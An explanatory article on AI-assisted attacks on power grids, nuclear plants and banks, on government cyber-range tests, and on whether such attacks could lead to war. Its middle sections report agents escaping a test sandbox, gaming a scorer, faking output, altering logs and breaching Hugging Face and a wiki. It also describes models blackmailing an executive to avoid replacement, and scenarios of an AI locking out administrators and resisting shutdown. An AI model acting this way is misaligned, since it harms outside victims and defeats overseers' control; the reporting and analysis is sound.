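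In a September 2026 laboratory test, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an attack on one industrial controller so that it worked on another. Such help could matter because utilities use many different devices, and someone who can attack one doesn't necessarily know how to attack another. The researchers still saw significant hurdles to repeating the attack without human guidance, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

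#### The British test range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can carry out an attack rather than only plan one. It built a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, in which a model has to complete seven steps. Many kinds of power station and factory have cooling towers, so the name doesn't imply a nuclear plant.

The first results were poor. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no model got past the third. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the exercise. The technology news site DIGIT reported that it got stuck on the part involving office computers. AISI cautioned at the time that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad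 at attacking industrial equipment.

The caution was justified, because a confident statement about what AI can't do to industrial systems would have been out of date within weeks. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a longer attack on a simulated office network in 6 of 10. The model dates from the spring, so its score probably understates what the best models could do by the end of the year.

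But AISI's networks are small, with nobody defending them who could notice an intrusion and cut it off, and each test begins after the attacker has got in. AISI says it can't infer from the results how the same models would perform against real networks with active defences, and it is building harder tests that include active defences.

The tests are most relevant to the first two steps of the nuclear story, access and command. A model good at finding software flaws could help an intruder get through a badly configured firewall. It couldn't send a message into a plant through a one-way device. The intruder would need a contractor's laptop or a dishonest employee for that, and computer skill helps less with getting either one.

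Even a failed attempt can do harm because, as Sabin notes, industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. At Browns Ferry, excess traffic stopped two pumps without any attacker. An AI that quickly tries thousands of things could cause the same kind of accident at a waterworks while only exploring.

### What Britain expects by 2028

In its annual report, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC said it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. It also thought Russia and China were highly likely to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by then, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye. British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" to mean a chance of about 80% to 90%, and "likely" to mean 55% to 75%. The ABC News article says the country will "likely" face such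 attacks, but its headline says that it "will".

The NCSC's prediction is confident but fairly modest. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, and it often affects only office computers. Critical infrastructure includes hospitals, airports, food companies and banks as well as power stations. The prediction would come true if criminals used AI-powered malware to lock one hospital's appointment system, even with no effect on the power supply.

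The NCSC also thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to improve and scale up old methods than to find new vulnerabilities. AI can find new ones too, and had helped researchers find the serious flaws in PHP only days before the report. But an attacker doesn't need a new flaw while so many old ones remain unfixed. *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, published in the commentary newsletter AND Magazine, cites USA Today on an FBI alert of 13 November. The alert was about a free AI tool that hackers were using to automate intrusions, from the first survey of a network to the theft of its data.

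If the NCSC is right, the most useful defences are routine ones, such as replacing old equipment, changing default passwords and backing up important files. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap". In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities take basic security measures, but Sabin reports that it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

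### A $100 billion blackout

The best-known figure for a much larger attack comes from Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He started with $100 billion in damage and worked backwards to the blackout that would cause it, which would affect around 100 million people for roughly a week.

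The figures are easy to check against one another:

100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

$100 billion ÷ 700 million = about $143 per person per day

The US economy produces around $240 per person per day, so the estimate implies that a blackout reduces output by a bit more than half. That seems reasonable for a rough calculation, because some businesses have generators and people can catch up on some work later.

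GovAI says this would be about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most about 56,000 customer-days. Accidents have come closer. In August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but most of them had power again within two days. An attacker would have to cut off twice as many people and stop engineers from restoring power for several times as long.

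Van der Merwe considers two ways to do this. An attacker could physically damage important equipment, which might take months to replace, or start a cascading blackout and keep interfering with the recovery. He finds no single technical obstacle that rules out either. The main limit seems to be organisation, because the attacker would need to use many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

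AI agents might weaken this limit, since it's easier to run a hundred copies of a program than to recruit and train a hundred skilled hackers. But the targets use different equipment, and some of the information about them may never have been online. GovAI also argues that an AI able to help low-skilled attackers do all this would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it without AI, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside active conflict. GovAI therefore thinks the scenario is a poor trigger for costly new safeguards. It suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage, which look much easier, might make a better threshold.

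In early November, Michael Snyder, an American author of books about prophecy and coming disasters, retold the scenario in his newsletter. He wrote that, according to GovAI, a single AI cyberattack could cut off power to 100 million people for a week and cost $100 billion, though smaller attacks were more likely. He left out the comparison with past attacks, the difficulty of coordinating so many operations, and the role of retaliation. He also quoted an account that called the scenario a forecast. GovAI had asked what it would take to cause $100 billion of damage, but Snyder's readers could easily think it had predicted that AI would do so.

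Snyder presented the scenario alongside real incidents, including the French refrigerators, the attack in Poland and the four-day shutdown in Britain. He gave no evidence that AI had played a part in any of the three. British officials had said the shutdown affected one small generator and never endangered the wider grid. Snyder also quoted a report that attacks on more than 100 American water facilities, in at least a dozen states, had caused only limited disruption. These incidents are good reasons for utilities to improve their security, but none came close to leaving 100 million people without power for a week.

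A smaller blackout is easier to imagine as a deliberate act. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which attackers strike a large American electricity company and about 1 million of its 7 to 9 million customers lose power. It also describes an attacker who wants to inflict billions in losses during an international crisis but stay below the level that would "trigger unequivocal retaliation". A government planning such an attack has a reason to limit the damage even if AI makes a larger attack possible.

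### False balances and stopped payments

Attackers have also targeted banks. A hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data about tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then used Claude Code to look for buyers, according to an account that Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* attributes to the security company CrowdStrike. Stealing data doesn't change anyone's balance or stop a payment, but it can expose people to fraud and be expensive for a company. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the cost of one breach at the credit agency Equifax at about $1.8 billion or more, including legal settlements and compulsory security improvements.

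A bank balance is a record of what the bank owes a customer. An intruder who adds $10 million to an account must also invent a source for the money, because banks record every transaction in at least two places. If the false entry names another bank as the source, neither that bank nor the central bank or other institution that settles payments between them will have a matching record. Staff will find the $10 million gap when they compare the records.

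An intruder who erased balances would cause chaos, but the bank could rebuild them from backups, statements and other banks' records. Since 2015 American banks have run a scheme called Sheltered Harbor, in which members store a protected copy of customers' account data away from their own networks every night. If an intruder instead made small changes for weeks before anyone noticed, the damage would be harder to repair, because the backups would contain the changes too and the bank would have to find the last good copy.

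A thief can profit from a false entry only by moving the money out before anybody checks. In February 2016 thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 fraudulent orders to move almost $1 billion out of the account of Bangladesh's central bank. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, where a bank questioned the transfer because of a misspelt name, and the money came back. Most of the other $81 million disappeared through casinos in the Philippines. An AI model would probably have corrected the spelling, but the thieves would still have needed accounts to receive the money and people to launder it.

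Customers can dispute card payments, and banks can sometimes recall a mistaken transfer. Large transfers between banks are usually final, so the sender needs the receiving bank's cooperation or a court order to get the money back. Cryptocurrency is more exposed, because no central institution can reverse a transfer. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, far more than the Bangladesh thieves took.

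#### When nobody can pay

An attacker can stop payments without forging matching records. Wages can fail to arrive and shops can be unable to take cards while everyone's balance stays correct. In November 2023, ransomware disabled computers at the New York arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which handled trades in US government bonds. Staff reportedly sent details of some trades by messenger on a USB stick. Other firms rerouted their business, and the market kept working.

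A longer stoppage at a larger bank would spread further, because banks use the payments they receive during the day to make their own. In 2020 the economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee estimated for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York what would happen if one of the five most active American banks couldn't send payments for a day. On average, the stoppage would seriously affect banks that held 38% of the rest of the system's assets. Central banks can lend to banks that are waiting to be paid, but they can't repair the computers of the bank that can't send payments.

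The greatest danger may be that customers lose confidence in their bank. They can't tell whether it has a technical fault or has lost their money, and during the outages of November 2026 a software bug at Chase fed talk of a rogue AI. A run can be very fast. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day because they feared it was insolvent, although no hacker was involved. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that it had found no significant run caused by a cyberattack, though smaller American banks had lost a modest share of their deposits after attacks. Clear announcements, deposit insurance and quick restoration of service make a run less likely.

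According to Entrepreneur, many AI industry insiders think a catastrophic AI event will happen within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out financial services, the internet, power or water. They may know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but not necessarily about how banks recover from attacks. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

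An attack on the grid could also keep people from their money, even if no bank was attacked. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes a hypothetical attack in 2030 after which people can't get money from their banks, and notes that finance relies heavily on electricity. Large banks have generators for their data centres, but most cash machines, card readers and customers' phones aren't backed up by generators, so people could struggle to buy food even if their bank's records were intact.

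## When AI agents break into systems on their own

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to. They were taking a test of their hacking ability, and the most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

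The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. To pass a task, an agent has to produce a secret code called a flag. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a set of computers sealed off except for one narrow connection for installing software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the program that handled this connection, and eventually reached the internet.

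METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then studied the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. On 8 July an agent that had decided it could not complete its task legitimately set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems. More than 50 others posted within a few hours, although each had its own sandbox, and about 1,200 took part between 7 and 13 July. They soon found a way to work out the flags without attacking anything. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

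The agents gained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have rewritten the company's private code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. IBTimes UK reports that the agents also obtained some private data and copied confidential test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials.

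Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, six days after the main attack ended, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. It had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another.

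Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026), which also suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The records published a month later make Fortune's suggestion hard to believe. Agents called others "poisoned" if they had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, and some agents tried to alter the logs. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, though the examples the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice.

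The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The evidence is fairly good, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and they took no payment from OpenAI. But that reasoning may not be a complete record of what caused the models' behaviour. The investigators also looked at only one week and did not assess how far the intrusion had spread.

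In some ways the intrusion resembled the popular picture of rogue AI. Hundreds of agents escaped their sandboxes, organised themselves and attacked a company. But they were trying to pass a test, whereas the agents in films usually turn against humanity. OpenAI had also given them the task, the computers, the tools and fewer restrictions than its public products have. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", according to AND Magazine's *AI keeps crossing lines*. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That was a personal opinion, and the records can't show whether there will be another warning. They do show that a leading developer failed to contain its own agents and learned of the damage after the victim did.

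### Other agents that crossed a line

OpenAI's agents also posted messages to each other on an obscure German wiki. Researchers from a group called Collusion found 18,000 posts there, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). The agents had a timed web-research task and were only supposed to read the internet, but they found a way to write to it. In their posts, they swapped answers, shared research and discussed ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several sites.

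This was a much smaller intrusion than the one at Hugging Face. The agents broke OpenAI's rules, but the reported harm to the wiki was mostly thousands of unwanted posts. Their motive is also less certain, because Collusion had access to the agents' posts but not their reasoning. A simpler explanation than a plot is that sharing answers would help them with a timed task.

OpenAI isn't the only company whose tests have affected outsiders. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The tests dated back to April. A harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

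In all these cases, the agents reached computers, accounts and websites. None is reported to have reached a controller, pump, breaker or other equipment that runs a physical process. This doesn't prove it has never happened, since companies don't publish everything, and the public took months to learn that the attackers in Poland had stopped a turbine. Agents have also completed simulated attacks on industrial networks in British government tests. But the reported incidents don't show that an AI has already taken over a power station.

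Machine compares the wiki with attacks that people carried out on the German grid at about the same time. Saboteurs fired conductive material at power lines near the Jänschwalde power station and temporarily shut down a generating unit. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne knocked out five more units, with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts.

### Would an AI protect its own power supply?

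An AI runs on computers, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to repair them. Some people therefore argue that even a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims nobody intended, would avoid causing a meltdown, since losing the power grid or the repair workers would stop it from achieving those aims. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued more generally that a sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources because both would help with almost any goal, even if it didn't fear death or value resources for their own sake.

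An AI's dependence on electricity is a much better reason for it to avoid destroying a continent's grid than to avoid wrecking one power station, because a single meltdown would do little to its power supply. The attack near Cologne removed as much capacity as about four large reactors, yet Germany's wider electricity supply remained stable. Data centres also have backup generators, and an AI could run in several countries at once.

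The political reaction might be a stronger deterrent. After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, including undamaged ones hundreds of kilometres away. If investigators blamed an AI for a meltdown, governments would probably search for every copy of it and might switch off many other AI systems as a precaution. An AI that could predict this would have a reason to stay away from reactors, or to hide its part in a meltdown.

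But that assumes an AI with aims that extend well beyond its current task, and the July agents don't clearly fit that description. Some volunteered to end their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. AND Magazine reports that they called this "permadeath". Ending one run among 1,200 isn't the same as losing every data centre, and it may have served the group's goal. Still, if an agent will give up its own chance of finishing a task, nobody should rely on it to protect itself, let alone the power grid.

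#### Harm as a side effect

An agent can cause a disaster without aiming for one. The agents gained nothing from damaging Hugging Face, but getting in helped with their real goal. In the same week, some of them tried to crash the programs in their test so that easier versions would load when the programs restarted. An agent that crashed a factory's control computer for a similar reason could stop a production line, even if its goal had nothing to do with the factory.

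This is a good reply to the argument about self-protection, because an AI can't avoid a harm it hasn't foreseen. But it explains a blackout or a ruined turbine better than a meltdown. The excess traffic at Browns Ferry led only to a safe shutdown. To melt the fuel, an agent would also have to disable the emergency cooling. It's unlikely to do that by accident while looking for something else, unless one fault affected several of the systems.

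#### Threats and orders

An AI might also threaten a meltdown that it had no reason to carry out. If the threat worked, the AI would get what it demanded and keep its electricity. Colossus, the computer in the 1970 film, rules by threat. Models have made smaller threats in experiments. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a simulated company in which models from several developers often tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers designed the situation to leave few other options, so the results show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

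A reactor would be difficult to use for blackmail. The AI would have to prove that it could reach the safety systems, and that proof would help the operators find the breach. They could then shut down the reactor and disconnect equipment. Decay heat falls quickly after a shutdown, so the threat would weaken during negotiations. Someone could believe a false threat and panic, though South Korea's nuclear company kept its reactors running despite the threats of 2014. A threat to keep cutting off a city's electricity would be easier to demonstrate and repeat.

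A person could order an AI to attack a plant. This would be a human-directed attack even if AI agents did all the work, and the AI's own need for electricity would matter very little because the motive would be the person's. States may hold back for fear of retaliation, but some groups have wanted mass casualties regardless of what happened to them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that hoped to hasten the end of the world, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Models can refuse such orders, which is a real barrier, but OpenAI weakened it for a legitimate test, and someone who downloads a model can try to remove it.

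### When people hand over the grid

For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. They found 40, but only 12 had outcomes specific enough to estimate their cost. Of those 12, four ended in human extinction, two ended in pandemics, and two involved critical infrastructure. Neither infrastructure scenario was about a reactor, and both came from *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), an essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux.

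In the first, American utilities hand much of the control of the power grid to increasingly capable AIs. The AIs turn out to be pursuing the wrong target, and they impose widespread blackouts to keep the grid in balance. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, so when there isn't enough power, human operators also cut off some customers to prevent a wider collapse. An AI that was rewarded for balancing the grid but penalized too little for blackouts could do the same thing far too often.

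The AIs in this story don't need to break in, because the blackouts can happen only if the utilities have already let them disconnect customers without a person's approval. The second step of the feared takeover, command, therefore comes from a management decision. The third, a cause of harm, comes from a badly chosen target, so an AI could cause the disaster even while following its target perfectly.

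To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. About 790 million people live there. If a tenth of the demand went unmet for 90 days, that would be roughly equivalent to

79 million people × 90 days = about 7 billion person-days

or ten times the disruption in GovAI's $100 billion blackout. The three months matter as much as the number of people. Engineers might take that long to replace damaged equipment, but if the equipment still worked, the scenario would have to explain why nobody could take the AIs offline and run the grid by hand, as crews did in Ukraine.

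The second story gives an answer, though for a different sort of AI. Organisations install a security AI that sharply reduces cyber incidents, and by 2027 it is used across the economy. In 2028 it begins to treat slow human decisions as a security risk and locks administrators out. When people try to shut it down, it classes that as an attack and restricts them further. Work at hospitals, ports and government offices slows severely. Staff eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI has embedded itself in backups and in machines' basic software, so recovery is slow and the United States asks other countries for aid.

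Here too, people first give the AI the important powers by letting it act on its own alarms, decide who may log in, and operate in many industries at once. Kalra and Boudreaux describe an AI that keeps improving security by its own measure without detecting that it is undermining the services it is supposed to protect. The least convincing part is that so many organisations would give one product the power to lock out everyone who could remove it. Some security software already has wide access, but a careful owner would keep an administrator's account and backups outside the AI's control.

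Stix and colleagues put the cost of this second story at $13.3 trillion, but that figure is much less reliable than it looks. They calculated the damage hurricanes Sandy and Maria would each have done if they had hit the whole United States as hard as they hit the places where they landed. The results were $1.28 trillion for Sandy and $25.4 trillion for Maria, which average to $13.3 trillion. The lower figure, which would still be a national disaster, seems a better guide because Maria destroyed homes and power lines across Puerto Rico, whereas a lock-out would leave buildings standing.

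By the same standards, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably count only as a "deviation", the Playbook's term for an event that causes limited harm and is easy to stop. The dividing line is about $1.4 billion in damage, and nothing published about the intrusion suggests damage near that amount.

### Limits on what an AI may do

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would make an AI dangerous enough to escape control, so Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what people let an AI do. The last column of the table shows how each of the three parts of their proposal would apply to an AI that helps run a power grid.

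| Limit | What it restricts | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The job an AI does and where it does it | It can forecast demand, but people decide who loses power |
| Affordances | The tools and connections it can use | It has no connection to the breakers that disconnect customers |
| Permissions | What it may do with those tools | It can read the list of administrators, but can't remove anyone |

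They classify critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, where owners should study how one failure could lead to others. In every setting, an AI should have only the access its task requires. They would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons regardless of the benefits or safeguards. On a grid, these limits would prevent the events of the first story if the owner kept to them, because the AI could recommend a blackout but not carry it out.

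Owners may not keep to limits on an AI's access, though. Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments towards giving AIs more freedom, because an AI that has to wait for approval is slower and less useful. They think society will eventually depend on AIs that have enough access to cause a disaster, and that either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then cause one. This prediction is hard to test because "eventually" sets no deadline. But the point about malfunctions is useful, because it means that even an AI with perfectly good aims would need limits on its access.

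Agents may also get around the limits. The Playbook treats this mainly as a risk from much more advanced AI, but it happened at Hugging Face within a year of the Playbook's publication. OpenAI's agents were allowed to do little except install software, and they used the connection provided for that to get out. A rule in a settings file fails if an agent can bypass the software that enforces it. Equipment that can hurt people is better protected by a device that physically can't pass commands inwards, or by a mechanical stop that no program can move.

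### Amodei's forecast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower and more cautious AI development. He warned that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one in July, but more capable, "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", IBTimes UK reports. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, and a persistent one is hard for the computers' owners to remove. Amodei thought the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

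Amodei was forecasting what such a swarm could do, not saying that one will do it. He has good reason to take the possibility seriously, since the July agents organised themselves in days and found flaws nobody knew about. His company sells AI, so he sees models before they are released, but dramatic claims about their power may also help him sell them. His call for a slower pace would restrict his own company too, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as advertising.

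Sceptics point out that the internet is made up of separately run networks, and that a botnet of AI agents would need enormous resources. In 2016 the Mirai botnet did take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, and an attack using it made Twitter and Netflix hard to reach for hours. But a home router can't run a leading AI model, which needs specialised chips and far more memory. A hijacked router could follow simple orders, but the agents giving them would have to run in data centres, where somebody pays the bill and can cut the power. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated the prototype responsible for most of it.

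The damage estimate is also very high by past standards. NotPetya, a destructive Russian program that spread around the world in 2017, cost about $10 billion, according to the White House. Even $200 billion would be 20 times that. Organising the attack, which GovAI identified as a problem for a grid attack, would also be harder here, because taking over the whole internet would involve far more targets, and defenders would be repairing machines in the meantime.

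Agents could still carry out a serious attack that falls well short of what Amodei describes. They might steal computing time or hide among a data centre's legitimate customers, and the July agents used one stolen account to relay their traffic. IBTimes UK notes that disrupting just a few widely used providers could affect banks, airlines and cloud services at the same time. A nuclear plant would be harder to reach this way, because a botnet could swamp its offices and public website with traffic but couldn't send a command back through a one-way device.

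## Whether a meltdown or blackout would lead to war

A meltdown or long blackout caused by an AI would lead to war only if the leaders of the affected country concluded that someone had caused it deliberately, that a particular state was responsible, that the evidence was good enough to act on, and that military force was a better response than sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack or a complaint to the United Nations.

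An explosion that was probably an accident helped start the Spanish-American War. On 15 February 1898 the American battleship Maine blew up and sank in Havana, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, killing about 260 sailors. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, American newspapers blamed Spain, and by late April the two countries were at war. In 1976 a study led by US Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's own ammunition. The two governments were already quarrelling over Cuban independence, so the explosion was only one cause of the war, but it made a peaceful settlement harder.

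A blackout on 28 April 2025 cut power to tens of millions of people in Spain and Portugal. The Spanish prime minister said he was ruling nothing out, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. The Spanish government did not accuse another country while the cause was being investigated. Seven weeks after the blackout, it announced that the grid had failed to control its voltage and that investigators had found no sign of a cyberattack.

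### Working out who did it

Investigators would first have to find out what broke before they could attribute a meltdown to anyone, and that can be slow. At Three Mile Island, engineers didn't see the damaged core until they lowered a camera into it in 1982, three years after the accident. Investigators could examine a plant's computers much sooner, but they would still have to tell an intrusion from a fault, trace the intruder through hijacked machines in several countries, and find out who gave the order. Intelligence agencies may have the best evidence but be unwilling to publish it.

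According to War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, it is hard to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation. The FBI took less than four weeks to blame North Korea for the 2014 cyberattack on Sony Pictures, but the American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack.

Officials can suspect a country of an attack before investigators find out who carried it out. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been teaching them.

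Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that people exaggerate how hard it is to identify who launched a cyberattack. A state that attacks a power grid to win a concession has to tell the victim what it wants, and the demand usually reveals who it is. This is a good argument about coercion, but it doesn't apply to an AI agent that makes no demands. If an agent damaged a plant while pursuing an unrelated task, investigators would find no motive that pointed to a government.

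Investigators might instead find traffic from a data centre in a rival country. That country's government could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack, but this would prove little, because it would also deny an attack it had ordered. The AI's developer might not be able to help at first, since OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only after the main attack was over.

Outside investigators later used the agents' transcripts to reconstruct much of what had happened. An AI developer's records could therefore make it easier to identify who was responsible than after an ordinary intrusion, but only if the affected country trusted them. A government that already suspected a rival would have little reason to accept files from one of that rival's companies.

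### When the law allows force

The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence against an "armed attack" or with the Security Council's authorisation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice said that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts that NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia sponsored, applies the same test to cyber operations, so one that kills people or causes serious physical damage can be an armed attack.

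A deliberate, deadly meltdown would probably pass this test. In a 2012 speech Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, listed triggering a nuclear plant meltdown as an example of a use of force. The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, while most other governments hold that only more serious uses of force can.

It's harder to say whether a blackout would count as an armed attack. The Tallinn experts disagreed about operations that cause severe disruption but no injuries or physical damage. They all considered Stuxnet a use of force, but only some thought it was an armed attack, even though it destroyed centrifuges.

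A war would also be harder to justify if the AI had acted on its own. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that an operation's effects decide whether it is an armed attack, whatever the intent behind it. But a state is normally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directed or controlled them, and governments disagree about how far they must stop private parties from launching harmful operations from their territory. Self-defence must also be necessary, so an injured country would struggle to justify bombing the developer's country if the government there had helped to shut the AI down.

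#### Attacks on nuclear power stations

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, governs how countries fight once a war has begun. Article 56 prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, even if they are military targets, when an attack could release radioactivity and cause severe civilian losses. It gives dams and dykes the same protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Works and installations containing dangerous forces* notes that reprisals against these sites are also prohibited.

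According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, a nuclear plant loses this protection if it supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations. Under the treaty, an attack must also be the only feasible way to end that support. Most national grids supply both homes and military bases, so opposing armies could easily disagree about whether a particular plant has lost its protection.

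Another article on Völkerrechtsblog argues that Article 56 covers too little, because it protects generating stations but no other nuclear facilities. A uranium enrichment plant or a separate store of used fuel falls outside it, though other rules of war still apply. Chernobyl has produced no electricity since 2000, but a Yale Law School report concluded that Russia violated Article 56 when it attacked and occupied the site in 2022, according to Arsenal Berlin's *The Yale Law School Report*. The report cited the more than 2.4 million kilograms of used fuel there.

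By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Russia and Ukraine are among them, but the United States, Israel and Iran aren't. Lawyers disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks under these rules. Under almost any view, an operation expected to melt a core would be an attack, but one that only switches off a plant might not be. A breach of Article 56 can be a war crime, but it doesn't by itself entitle other countries to go to war.

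### How governments have responded

Even a very large release of radioactivity over a rival's territory need not lead to war. Radioactivity from Chernobyl reached Western Europe during the Cold War, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Western governments criticised the secrecy and restricted food. Within five months, dozens of countries had signed treaties to warn one another of nuclear accidents and help after them. Several countries restricted food imports from Japan after Fukushima, and Three Mile Island caused no international crisis. But everyone accepted that these were accidents, so they don't show how a government would react if it suspected an attack.

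Israel's air strikes on reactors are a better test of whether a country would go to war over an attack on its reactor. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and announced the strike. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, complained to the UN. In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, which denied the site was a reactor and didn't retaliate. Neither reactor was operating, though, so neither government had to deal with fallout or mass evacuation.

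Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and its response was also restrained at first. In November 2010 its president admitted that software had caused problems with some centrifuges, but he played down the damage, and Iran went on enriching uranium. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks that disrupted US banks' websites and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012. Many analysts see these attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet, although economic sanctions gave Iran another motive.

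Poland responded to the December 2025 attack with police work and political measures. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in January that the evidence pointed to groups linked to Russian intelligence. His government pressed for a stricter cybersecurity law, and CERT Polska published its findings so that utilities in other countries could protect themselves. Neither Poland nor its NATO allies responded with force, but restraint was fairly easy because customers had kept their heat and electricity.

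A count of cyber operations between states, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), shows the same pattern. Of these operations, 78% drew no counterstrike. Another 15% drew a cyber response, and only two of those responses were more severe than the original attack. Seven operations, or 6%, drew a conventional response. The count dates from around 2015, and most of the operations it covers did much less harm than a meltdown would.

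Armies have also attacked or fought around nuclear sites in wars that were already under way or had other causes. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, after invading Ukraine. Zeith and Giorgou (2022) warned in *Dangerous forces* that protracted fighting around the plant risked a reactor accident. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Iran's nuclear programme was one reason for that war, but no leak or hacked reactor started it.

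### What people choose in experiments

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, two political scientists, tested whether cyberattacks make people more likely to escalate a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019) describes their simulation, which involved about 1,000 adults in each of three countries: the United States, Russia and Israel. Participants advised an invented country called Green in a territorial dispute with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons. Only some participants read that a cyber incident had triggered the crisis, and only some could respond with cyber operations.

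| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
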